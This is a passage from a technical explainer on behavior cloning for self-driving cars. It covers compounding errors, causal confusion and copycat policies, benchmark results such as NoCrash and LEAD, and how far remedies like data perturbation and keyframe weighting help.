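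Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks such as making a simulated stick figure walk and playing an Atari game, and longer episodes didn't make the copies noticeably worse. The demonstrator was itself a neural network, and the copies had the same network design, so an exact match was possible. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences did cause more errors, apparently because they needed a more complicated policy. The team also proved that under these favorable conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, does better for every set of candidate policies, though they expect interaction to help in many practical cases.

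Even at its best, this result guarantees little about emergencies. The SHRP 2 driving study recorded about one near-crash per 2,000 trips. A policy that failed in every near-crash but copied the demonstrator perfectly on all other trips would depart from the demonstrator on only 0.05% of trips, which is excellent by this measure.

### Steering is not a multiple-choice question

Both kinds of bound depend on the policy sometimes matching the demonstrator exactly, but a network that outputs steering as a real number will practically never do so. If the demonstrator's steering value is 0.02 and the policy outputs 0.0201, the actions count as different, so ε is about 1 even for an excellent policy.

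Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead and got a much more pessimistic result. They constructed control tasks in which a policy can have a small error in the demonstrator's situations, but its error in operation grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power T over T decisions, up to a ceiling. Over 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving, that is a factor of about 130. The result applies to any policy that outputs a single, smoothly varying action and is trained only on recordings, whatever the training method. It applies even when the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance would die out if nobody touched the controls.

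A simplified version of the argument has only one dimension. Let x be the car's deviation from the demonstrator's path. Suppose the deviation at the next step is either always 1.1x or always −1.1x, plus the policy's correction. The demonstrator never deviates, so the recordings don't show which rule is true. For small deviations, a smooth policy's correction is roughly kx for some number k, so the next deviation is either (k + 1.1)x or (k − 1.1)x. These two factors differ by 2.2, so whatever k is, at least one of them lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and in that case the deviation grows at every step. This example is not a stable system, but the full construction uses more dimensions to produce the same effect in a stable one.

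In simulations of one such task, a cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random control signals did better than every learned policy because the system would have settled down on its own.

The number 1.05 comes from the construction, not from measurements of a car. Simchowitz and colleagues also point out that the problem is avoidable when the system's behavior is known, and engineers know a great deal about how a car responds to steering. Still, the construction suggests that errors can grow rapidly even when they are small on recorded driving and the system looks harmless.

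They also found several ways around the problem. Policies that turn random noise into an action did better in the simulations, as did policies that commit to several actions at a time. In traffic, though, a car that commits to eight actions at a time, at ten actions a second, can't react to anything new for up to 0.8 seconds. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, even plain behavior cloning limits the growth of errors. But for some unstable systems, no method that relies only on ordinary recordings avoids exponential growth in errors.

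### ChauffeurNet: making up the missing mistakes

Years before this theory, Bansal and colleagues had broadened Waymo's training data for ChauffeurNet by altering the recorded paths to include situations missing from the demonstrations. Kieto notes that NVIDIA's engineers had tried something similar in 2016 by shifting and rotating camera images. Altering the data was easier for ChauffeurNet because a computer could redraw its top-down input.

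To alter a path, they kept its start and end but moved the car's position near the middle by up to half a meter forward or back and up to half a meter sideways. They also turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The policy learns from the second half of the curve how to get back from the displaced position. They discarded curves that were too sharp to drive, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve for no reason.

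Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or over a curb. The team kept these on purpose, because they had added losses that penalize exactly that. For each of ten moments over the next two seconds, the network predicts a map of where the car will be. The collision loss measures how much this map overlaps with other road users:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

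One loss penalizes the probability that the car covers any map pixel containing another road user. A second does the same for pixels that aren't road. A third penalizes any part of the car that lies outside the strip covered by the target path, whatever the car's speed.

The collision loss soon stops having any effect on the original recordings. They contain no collisions, so once the policy has learned to stay close to the recorded path, the overlap with other objects is almost zero. The altered paths keep the collision loss useful throughout training, but they also create a conflict. When an altered path goes through a parked car, the imitation loss rewards the policy for following the path and the collision loss penalizes it for doing so.

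Bansal and colleagues tried two solutions. The first halves the weight of the imitation losses. The second, imitation dropout, switches those losses off for a random half of the examples, so that only the added losses count there. The table shows their results for five versions in two simulated closed-loop tests with 20 scenarios each.

| Version | Recovered after displacement | Parked car on the right |
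|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Never | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it |
| With altered paths | In the slower half of scenarios | Hit it about half the time |
| With altered paths and added losses | In the slower half of scenarios | Hit it about half the time |
| Same, imitation losses at half weight | Always | Hit it about half the time |
| Same, imitation dropout instead | Always | Hit it 10% of the time |

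In the displacement test, the car approached a curve from different positions, at different angles and speeds. Plain cloning failed completely, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that covariate shift is a practical problem. The same policy, like the other four versions, did well with stop signs, red lights and lane-keeping. It also had an advantage that many cloned policies lack: the team hid the car's past motion in half of its training examples so that it wouldn't just continue what it had been doing.

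The parked-car test combined four locations with five starting speeds, so the final version's 10% collision rate means it collided in two of 20 scenarios. Bansal and colleagues point out that at the highest speeds there may not have been enough time to steer around the car. The difference from the other versions is still large, which suggests that the new examples and losses weren't enough on their own and that the policy also had to stop imitating some of the time.

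The final version, trained with imitation dropout, wasn't best in every test. In another 20 scenarios, the car came up behind a slower one. In the two with the largest speed difference, the final version tried to go around the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road, while the version with half-weight imitation losses did better. The final version also drove a real Waymo car and handled stop signs and turns, but the paper shows this in videos and gives no failure rate.

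In an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of ordinary recorded driving, plain cloning predicted paths closer to the demonstrator's than the final version did, although it was by far the worse driver. Relying on that test would have led the team to choose the wrong policy. On altered examples, where the car started out of place, plain cloning had larger errors than the version trained on altered paths. Ordinary recordings contain few displaced cars, so a policy can score well on them without being able to recover.

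### Drift and emergencies are different problems

The table shows that, with half-weight imitation losses, the policy recovered from every displacement but still hit the parked car about half the time. A parked car is hardly an emergency, but the result shows that a policy can correct its own drift and still fail to handle a problem it didn't cause.

Small errors can cause an emergency, for example when the car drifts over the center line into the path of oncoming traffic. An emergency can also take the car outside its training data, even if the policy first reacts correctly. A swerve around a fallen scooter may avoid a collision but leave the car at an angle and speed that ordinary driving never produces, and the policy then has to recover without having seen examples of that situation.

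But an emergency can happen without any drift. A child can step out from between two parked cars even when the policy has kept the car in the middle of the lane and done everything the demonstrator would have done. Altering the car's path in the training data doesn't add events like this, and DAgger collects the right reaction only if one happens while the policy is driving. The final version of Bansal and colleagues' policy sometimes drove too aggressively in new and rare situations, and they expected that fixing this would require practice in simulation, perhaps with training by reward.

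## How the policy learns the wrong cues

A driving policy can fail to brake for a child who steps into the road, even when the child is in clear view of the camera and the policy has braked thousands of times before. It may never have learned to brake for what is in the road, because training favors any cue that reliably accompanies the demonstrator's action, including cues the demonstrator ignored. Researchers use the term causal confusion for a policy's reliance on a cue that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it.

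*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, which compares two hypothetical policies with the same network design, trained on the same drives. One gets camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low error in training, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and with no human driver to press the pedal, the light never comes on.

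### The brake light in numbers

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and over 1,000 frames the driver brakes five times for two seconds each. The driver is braking in 100 frames and not braking in the other 900. Suppose also that a dashboard light, visible in every frame, shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The light is on in 100 frames. The driver is still braking in 95 of them and has just released the pedal in the other five. The light is off in 900 frames, and in five of them the driver has just started to brake. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on therefore matches the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames, even though it ignores everything outside the car.

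De Haan and colleagues explain the correlation with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects:

$$(X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}) \;\rightarrow\; X^{t}_{1},\, X^{t}_{2},\, \ldots \qquad\qquad X^{t}_{\text{cause}} \;\rightarrow\; A^{t}$$

X^t is what the policy observes at moment t, split into factors such as the position of a pedestrian and the state of the brake light. A^t is the action the driver takes next. The previous observation and action influence all the current factors. For example, a pedestrian who was in the road a tenth of a second ago is still there, and the light is on because the driver was braking. Only some of these factors, such as the pedestrian but not the light, influence the driver's next action. The light and the action are still correlated, because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is also why the driver is still braking.

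An intervention, written "do", shows whether an arrow exists. It means setting a factor by hand instead of just observing it. If someone switched the dashboard light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as usual, which in this example is 10% of the time:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95 \qquad\quad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

Behavior cloning learns how likely the demonstrator was to brake when the brake light was on. Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so that probability no longer describes what a good driver would do. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can get the probabilities right under every intervention, such as switching the light on independently of braking, only if it has the right causal graph.

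### Why held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake

Testing a network on held-out recordings shows whether it has merely memorized its training examples, but doesn't expose causal confusion. In the held-out drives, the brake light still comes on when the driver brakes, so the brake-light policy is again right in 99% of frames, and its rule fails only when the policy itself is driving.

More careful statistics on the same recordings may not help either. One could check whether a factor still helps to predict the action once the previous observation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a false cue. Taken alone, the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the false cue carried 0.65. Given the previous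 observation and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the false cue carried the most. The previous moment almost completely determines the current one, so the real causes add little.

Recordings from a car with a broken brake light would help, because the light would no longer come on when the driver braked. But someone would first have to suspect that the policy was relying on the light, and a camera image contains many other things that might coincide with braking.

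To test whether networks pick up such cues, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than networks without the number but played worse.

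A car's past path is a more natural source of false cues. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and co-authors, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the past path as an input. The policy that had it predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 instead of 0.989. But it averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38, and 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30. This experiment alone is too noisy to be the strong evidence De Haan and colleagues call it. The spread around the 6.49 collisions was 5.72, so the two policies' results overlap a great deal. Other teams had seen the same pattern, though, including Bansal and colleagues with ChauffeurNet.

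### The copycat problem

The car's own motion reveals the driver's last action almost as well as a dashboard light does, and it is much harder to mask. Comparing two frames can show whether the car was stopped or cruising. The policy often uses this motion to infer what the demonstrator was just doing, then predicts more of the same. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

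In the 1,000 frames from the brake-light example, the driver's action is the same as in the previous frame 99% of the time. A policy that always repeats the last action is therefore 99% accurate. It is wrong only on the five frames where braking has to begin and the five where it can end.

In a recording, each of these errors lasts a tenth of a second. The next frame comes from a car whose driver is already braking, so the policy copies the braking and is right again. On the road, the policy has no driver to copy, so if it misses the moment to start braking, it repeats its own last action and keeps going until the car hits something.

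In routine driving, whatever the driver did a tenth of a second ago is nearly always a good guide to what to do now. In an emergency it suddenly isn't, which is why the copycat problem matters so much there. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The demonstrator brakes on seeing the pedestrian, while a copycat policy usually brakes late or doesn't brake at all.

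An open-loop test can fail to reveal the problem even if it consists entirely of emergencies. In a three-second clip of 30 frames, a driver might cruise for one second, see a child and brake for two. The action changes only once, so a policy that repeats the driver's last action gets 29 of the 30 frames right, or 97%, although it would have hit the child.

It may seem strange that training would settle on copying when a policy that watched the road could get the changes right as well. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when this happens:

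$$\text{MSE}(\theta_{R^{*}}) > \varepsilon_{CP}$$

Training favors copying past actions over the policy that would drive best when copying has a lower average squared error on the recordings. If we set copying's squared error to 1 in each frame where the action changes in a way that past actions don't predict, and to 0 elsewhere, its average error is the share of such frames. Even the best driving policy makes some errors on recordings, for example because the images are hard to interpret or the demonstrator is inconsistent. If its average error is 2% and copying's is 1%, training favors copying.

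Wen and colleagues say that this argument isn't fully rigorous, and it leaves out policies that partly copy and partly respond to the road. But it suggests when policies are more likely to learn to copy, such as when the camera is faster. At 20 frames a second, the same ten changes are spread over 2,000 frames, and the error from copying falls to 0.5%.

Cloned policies repeat themselves more than their demonstrators do. In a 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a simulated robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, a cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than its demonstrator's, and in one task the prediction error was only an eighth as large. Some policies cloned from a running robot never started moving.

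The most direct evidence for driving comes from an experiment by Chuang and colleagues. They took moments when a car was moving and a cloned policy chose to drive on, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The policy now stopped in 41% of these cases, even though the current view was unchanged and nothing in it required a stop.

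### NoCrash: heavy traffic and stuck cars

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, is the fullest study of these failures in driving. It introduced NoCrash, a set of closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. A policy has to complete the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic, and in dense traffic with many pedestrians, some of whom cross without warning. It fails a route if it has more than a slight collision or runs out of time. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure unless it leads to a crash.

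The demonstrator was a program that had access to the simulator's internal information and drove for more than 400 hours in one small town. After removing faulty and duplicate recordings, the team had 100 hours, of which they normally used ten. Their policy received a single camera image, the car's speed and a route command. The table shows how many routes it completed with and without a training change that I describe below.

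| Traffic | Training town | New town and weather | Training town, without the change | New town and weather, without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% | 92% | 66% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% | 72% | 54% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% | 28% | 13% |

The modified network also learns to predict the car's speed from the image. To do this well, it has to detect things in the scene that correlate with speed, such as free road ahead or the color of a traffic light. These are also better reasons to accelerate or brake than the car's measured speed.

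The policy's success rate fell by more than half between empty streets and dense traffic. Causal confusion is probably only part of the reason, because a rival system that estimated a few quantities, such as the state of the traffic light, and then drove by fixed rules also completed only 42% of the routes in dense traffic.

Causal confusion is much easier to see in cars that stop and never start again. In the recordings, a stationary car, for example at a red light, is nearly always still stationary a moment later. The policy can therefore learn to apply no throttle when its speed is zero, so it stops at a red light and stays there after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. It can occur even when the policy sees no past frames, because the speed reading alone shows that the car has stopped. A stuck car is less dangerous than one that doesn't brake,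 but both failures occur because the policy treats the car's current motion as a reason to continue it.

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of routes that failed because the car got stuck rose with the amount of data. In most of the tests, including dense traffic and new surroundings, the policy trained on ten hours did best. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the extra hours contained mostly the same few behaviors on the same streets. The training town has only 2.9 kilometers of road, so a fleet that records in many cities may not reach this limit as soon.

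The policy also reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were common in the training data. If that holds more generally, such policies may react worse in emergencies, which often involve something unusual in the road.

Chance played a large part too. The team trained the same network 12 times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They report that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42% depending on the seed (the match with the success rate in the table is a coincidence). Starting from a network already trained to recognize photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% in empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. In one comparison of two networks that differed only in their seed, one ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason. The recordings apparently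 didn't determine when to brake, so what each network learned depended partly on chance.

### Trying out which cues matter

If the trouble is that recordings can't separate causes from accompanying cues, the obvious remedy is to intervene. The method of de Haan and colleagues does so in two stages:

1. Engineers train a network on the recordings while hiding a random selection of its inputs, and they also give it a list of the hidden ones. Each selection is a hypothesis about what the demonstrator responds to. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ hypotheses, and the one network can act on any of them.
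2. They let the network act under different hypotheses and record the total reward of each run. A linear regression estimates whether using each input helps, and later runs favor the inputs that do.

Runs that used the brake light would go worse than runs that ignored it, so the method would drop it. In MountainCar and a one-legged robot task, the method found the right inputs within tens of runs. In Pong and one other game, it removed all of the loss caused by the false cue.

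In a second version, the demonstrator gives the right action for the situations where the hypotheses disagree most. This version took far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the robot, but it didn't work in the video games.

In real emergencies, both versions have the same problem as DAgger, because someone would have to let a policy that may ignore children drive toward a child. De Haan and colleagues suggest scoring runs by reward when asking a human driver is too dangerous, but the policy still has to drive those runs, so this is safe only in a simulator.

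The method also needs inputs that already correspond to separate things, such as the ball and the paddles in Pong. De Haan and colleagues didn't test it on driving. In 2021, Wen and colleagues wanted to compare it with their own method but found that it didn't scale to camera images.

### Remedies that need only recordings

The other remedies put nobody in danger, because they change how the policy learns from existing recordings. One of them, Codevilla and colleagues' speed prediction, raised success in every row of the table, most of all in an empty new town, but some cars still got stuck.

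The simplest approach is to hide past frames at random during training, as Bansal and colleagues did. This keeps the policy from relying entirely on those frames, but copying from them still lowers its training loss whenever they are visible.

Wen and colleagues' 2020 method instead aims to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from that summary, and training adjusts the policy to make those predictions fail. The adversary also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. The policy needs that information because a driver who was braking usually should still be braking. The method raised a simulated walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, but Wen and colleagues report that the improvement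 with camera images wasn't yet significant.

Their 2021 method makes copying more expensive. They first train a small network to predict the demonstrator's action from past actions alone. Where its prediction is badly wrong, the demonstrator has probably just responded to something, so those frames get a larger weight w_t in the loss:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} w_t\,\big(\pi_{\theta}(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t\big)^2$$

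Here õ_t stands for the current and recent observations. The start of an emergency stop gets a large weight without anyone having to find and label it. But every routine change also gets a large weight. If a driver starts braking once a mile, 100,000 miles contain 100,000 such moments but, at the 100-Car rate, only 38 near-crashes. Emergencies would still make up a tiny part of the heavily weighted frames.

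When Wen and colleagues set the weights too high, the policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. They also warn that the method could give large weights to frames in which the recorded action is wrong.

Chuang and colleagues divide the policy into two parts. The first takes the recent frames and learns to predict only how the action will change, a task where knowing the last action helps much less. The second takes the current frame and the first part's internal features, and it chooses the action. Training the second part can't alter the first, because such changes would let the information about past actions back in. Both parts are necessary. When the team drove with the first alone, it failed every route.

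The table compares these methods in dense NoCrash traffic in the training town. Wen and colleagues report the percentage of routes completed, while Chuang and colleagues report the number of episodes completed on 25 routes in four kinds of weather.

| Method | Wen and colleagues (2021), speed given | Wen and colleagues (2021), speed withheld | Chuang and colleagues, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
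| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Recent frames, plain cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Hiding past frames at random | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| Weighting changes | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Predicting the change in action | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |

Both weighting changes and predicting them clearly beat plain cloning from the same frames. Hiding past frames and adversarial removal made little difference. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DAgger did no better than weighting, even with at least 120,000 answers from the demonstrator. Small differences mean little, though, because each team trained only three policies per method, and plain cloning scored 25.7 in one paper and 34.1 in the other under similar conditions.

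The first two rows show that past frames can hurt or help. When the policy was given its speed, adding them reduced success from 42.7% to 33.0%. When it wasn't, adding them raised success from 9.2% to 25.7%, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. So a policy that uses only the current frame avoids the copycat problem but lacks information that matters in emergencies, such as whether a child at the curb is standing still or running toward the road. With the speed given, even the weighting method only matched the single-frame policy.

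Chuang and colleagues also repeated their frozen-frame test on the improved policies. The share of needless stops fell from 41% to 23% with weighting and to 16% with their own method. Copying became less common but didn't disappear, and the policy trained with their method still failed about half of the dense-traffic episodes.

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out that a policy that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but hits other cars more often, so they count both failures. Their method compresses a top-down view of the scene into 128 variables and keeps only the ones whose past values help predict the car's speed. Only two did. They report over 75% fewer stuck cars and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. However, the selection rule isn't a real test of causes. A brake light can help predict speed without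 affecting it, and the rule is reliable only if the variables include everything that influences speed.

Eye tracking offers information that ordinary recordings lack. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a policy so that its network responded most strongly to the same parts of the image. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker when it drives. Its driving score was 8.2% better than plain cloning on routes from the training data and 8.5% better on new ones. The team trained one network per method, and Codevilla and colleagues found that results differ between seeds, so part of this gain could be luck.

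Gaze data also have to come from attentive drivers, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded drives in which someone was distracted. The 100-Car study found that real emergencies often begin with a driver looking away, and gaze recordings from those drives would direct the policy's attention to the wrong place. Even directing a policy's attention to the right place doesn't stop it from repeating its last action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for this copycat problem and leave it to future research.

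### Large policies in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used fairly small networks in simulators and games, so they are weak evidence about how often the large policies of 2025 and 2026 copy their own motion. Large policies could still do so, because their data can include the car's recent path, as Waymo's 2025 data set does. The nuScenes scores from simply extending the car's past motion suggest that copying can still help a policy score well, but they don't show that large policies copy.

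Wen and colleagues' condition gives some reason to expect less copying in newer policies. A larger network should interpret the scene better, which reduces the error of a policy that relies on the scene and gives copying less of an advantage. Many newer policies also predict several seconds of driving instead of the next pedal position. Drivers change what they are doing within five seconds far more often than within a tenth of a second, so continuing the past motion gives a worse prediction.

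A car usually follows only the beginning of a planned path before the policy plans a new one. Over the first half second, continuing the car's recent motion is nearly always close to what the demonstrator did, and more hours of routine driving don't change that. Chuang and colleagues' frozen-frame test could show how much a particular large policy relies on the car's past motion, and it requires only recordings and access to the network.

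## When the demonstrator knows more than the policy

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on information that the policy never receives, so the policy can't reproduce the action however well it interprets the scene. This differs from the case where a policy brakes in response to a dashboard light instead of a pedestrian, because that policy does have the pedestrian in its inputs.

Call the missing information u. The demonstrator's action depends on u and on the observation o, but the policy receives only o. With a squared loss, the best it can do is output the demonstrator's average action over all the values u might have:

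$$\pi^{*}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(o,u)\mid o\big] = \sum_{u} P(u\mid o)\,\pi_E(o,u)$$

Here π_E is the demonstrator's rule for choosing an action, and P(u|o) is the probability of each value of u given the observation. A policy that outputs probabilities instead of a single action learns how often the demonstrator took each action, which mixes the values of u in the same way. If something visible tends to accompany u, the policy can use it as a stand-in. Otherwise some error always remains. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) point out in *RAIL* that the lowest achievable imitation loss is above zero whenever the demonstrator acts differently in situations with identical policy inputs.

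### A child behind a bus

Suppose a data set contains 10,000 scenes of a bus stopped at the curb, with practically identical camera images. In 100 of them, a child behind the bus is about to step into the road. The demonstrator is a program that reads everyone's position from the simulator's memory, so it brakes fully in those 100 scenes, well before the child comes into view. In the other 9,900, it drives past at 15 meters per second.

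If the policy outputs a braking strength b between 0 and 1, its average squared error is

$$0.01\,(1-b)^2 + 0.99\,b^2$$

The mean squared error is smallest at b = 0.01, so the policy applies 1% of full braking in every scene, which is too little to protect a child. Its error is then 0.0099, and training on a million more scenes wouldn't lower it. A policy that outputs probabilities would assign braking a probability of 1%. If it picks actions at random with those probabilities, it brakes in about 100 of 10,000 scenes, but only about one of those 100 has a child in it. If it always takes the most likely action, it never brakes.

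A person who couldn't see behind the bus might slow down every time, because a car needs about 31 meters to stop from 15 meters per second but only about ten from seven meters per second, assuming a one-second reaction and firm braking. The program never slows down as a precaution, because its input always shows whether a child is there. Its recordings contain only emergency stops and passes at full speed, so a policy that slowed down for every bus would have a larger loss.

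The recordings also don't show how to react once the child is visible. By then the program's car has already slowed or stopped, so no frame shows a child stepping out in front of a car at full speed, which is the situation the policy will be in. The policy may still brake if it has learned to from other scenes with visible pedestrians, but these 100 emergency stops haven't helped it learn that.

The policy may learn to rely on a visible cue in place of the hidden child. Some cues are reasonable, such as a bus with its doors open. Others are coincidences in a small data set, such as a shop sign visible in most of the 100 scenes. The car's own speed is the most misleading cue. Close to the bus, every recorded car still at full speed has a clear road, because the program would have braked for a child. A policy that uses its speed as an input can therefore learn that driving fast means there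 is no child. When it drives, it reaches the bus at full speed every time, including the one time in 100 when there is a child.

### LEAD: a demonstrator that is easier to copy

Nguyen and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test how much this kind of mismatch matters. They started with a network that copied the hand-written program PDM-Lite and identified three differences, which they call asymmetries, where PDM-Lite had information that the network lacked.

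The problem in the bus example is visibility asymmetry. To reduce it, the team limited the program to information the network's sensors could pick up. The modified program, called LEAD, ignores road users outside the camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car, and takes weather and time of day into account. It responds only to traffic lights visible to the camera. Speed-limit signs are often out of view, so it drives no faster than the traffic around it, even where the limit is higher.

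Uncertainty asymmetry arises because PDM-Lite has exact speeds and can safely leave tiny margins. Suppose it turns across the path of an oncoming car that is 60 meters away and traveling at 15 meters per second. The turn takes 3.7 seconds and the car arrives in 4.0, so PDM-Lite clears its path in time. If a network makes the same turn because it estimates the car's speed at 15 meters per second, but the actual speed is 16.5, the car arrives after 3.6 seconds and hits it. LEAD therefore treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic. It also brakes near visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

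Intent asymmetry is a difference in the route information available to the demonstrator and the network. PDM-Lite has the full, detailed route, but the network got only one target point, a coordinate further along it. When that point was in the next lane, the network steered aggressively toward it regardless of the traffic in between. When the point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the network failed to plan a coherent path. Both failures happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility wasn't the cause. The original network took in the target point through a small module near its output, after processing the scene. The team removed that module, fed the point in alongside the scene information, and then supplied three points (previous, current and next) instead of one.

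The table shows the driving score after each step. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometers and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 meters. Each score is an average over three trained networks, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Network copying PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Network copying LEAD | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
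| Target point fed in with the scene | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Changing the demonstrator raised the score on the long routes by half, with the same network and the same amount of data. LEAD is easier to copy than PDM-Lite but doesn't drive better by this measure, since both score 73 on Longest6 v2 and about 97 on Bench2Drive.

The experiment doesn't show which of LEAD's changes mattered, because the team measured the visibility and uncertainty changes only together. Some of these changes just make the demonstrator more cautious, and a cautious demonstrator is safer to copy imprecisely even if it has no information hidden from the policy. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that a slightly conservative demonstrator with realistic sensing may be easier to learn from, but LEAD's results can't separate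 the effect of conservatism from that of realistic sensing.

The changes to the route information are also hard to interpret. Moving the target point gave the network no new information, yet it helped more on the long routes than adding two more points did. The extra points added only 1.4 on those routes, which is within the spread between training runs. Infractions fell overall, but the car strayed from its route more often because the pull toward the target point had also been correcting its drift.

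More data, more sensors and a larger network raised the score on Longest6 v2 to 62, still short of the demonstrator's 73. The network did far worse on longer routes in an unfamiliar town. Nguyen and colleagues blame most of the remaining gap on compounding errors and the network's inability to recover after leaving the route.

LEAD also solves only part of the bus problem. If the program doesn't react to the hidden child, it arrives at full speed and brakes when the child appears, so the recordings now contain a cue the policy can use. But the precautions that Nguyen and colleagues describe are for darkness, rain and visible road users. To teach a policy to slow down for the bus, a demonstrator has to slow down because its view is blocked.

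### Actions the demonstrator never needs

A policy with less information than the demonstrator may still be able to do the task well, but by acting differently. Mammadov and colleagues built a small grid world in which a "teacher" program observes all the cells around it, while its "student" observes only the three in front and has to turn to check the others. The teacher reached the goal every time, while a student trained by behavior cloning reached it in 12% of attempts.

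The task was possible even with the limited view. A student trained by reward with that view succeeded every time because it learned to turn and look. The teacher had no reason to do this, so the cloned student had no example to copy. DAgger raised success only to 15%, because its extra answers came from the same teacher. When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the teacher's full view, imitation worked about as well as the teacher or came close.

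A driver who can't see past a bus can creep forward to get a better view. A demonstrator program that already has data on what is behind the bus doesn't need to, so querying it further won't produce a demonstration of creeping.

Mammadov and colleagues' method trains the teacher on a compressed summary that keeps only what both teacher and student observe. The teacher therefore had to learn to look around, and the student matched its 100% success. When they let the reward training alter the summary, the teacher's private information got back into it and the student's success fell to 18%. But these are toy tasks chosen to have a large gap, and DAgger reached 84% in another of them, so the harm depends heavily on what is hidden from the student.

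Extra information can also be useful. In *Learning by cheating*, which gave the method its name, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a network on an exact map of nearby lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a second network to copy the first using only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a route command. The second network was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and it beat the previous best in dense NoCrash traffic by 18 percentage points. Extra information does harm when the policy can't recover it, but this network could presumably recover much of the map from the image, so the first network's knowledge mostly made learning easier.

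### When more data cannot help

A policy can sometimes do as well as the demonstrator even when it lacks information the demonstrator has. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this is possible for a single decision. Their example uses drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not the brake light of the car in front. The driver responds to that light, and it also affects whether the driver's action turns out well. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always succeeds, while a policy that perfectly matches the driver's behavior in the recordings succeeds half the time.

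If the hidden factor influenced only the action, imitation would work. For example, if some drivers change lanes early out of habit and this doesn't affect safety, a policy that reproduces the mix of early and late lane changes will do as well as the drivers on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation can be guaranteed to match the demonstrator only if the policy's inputs include a set of variables that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. In the bus example, the policy's inputs include no such set, because the child affects both the braking and what happens if the car doesn't brake.

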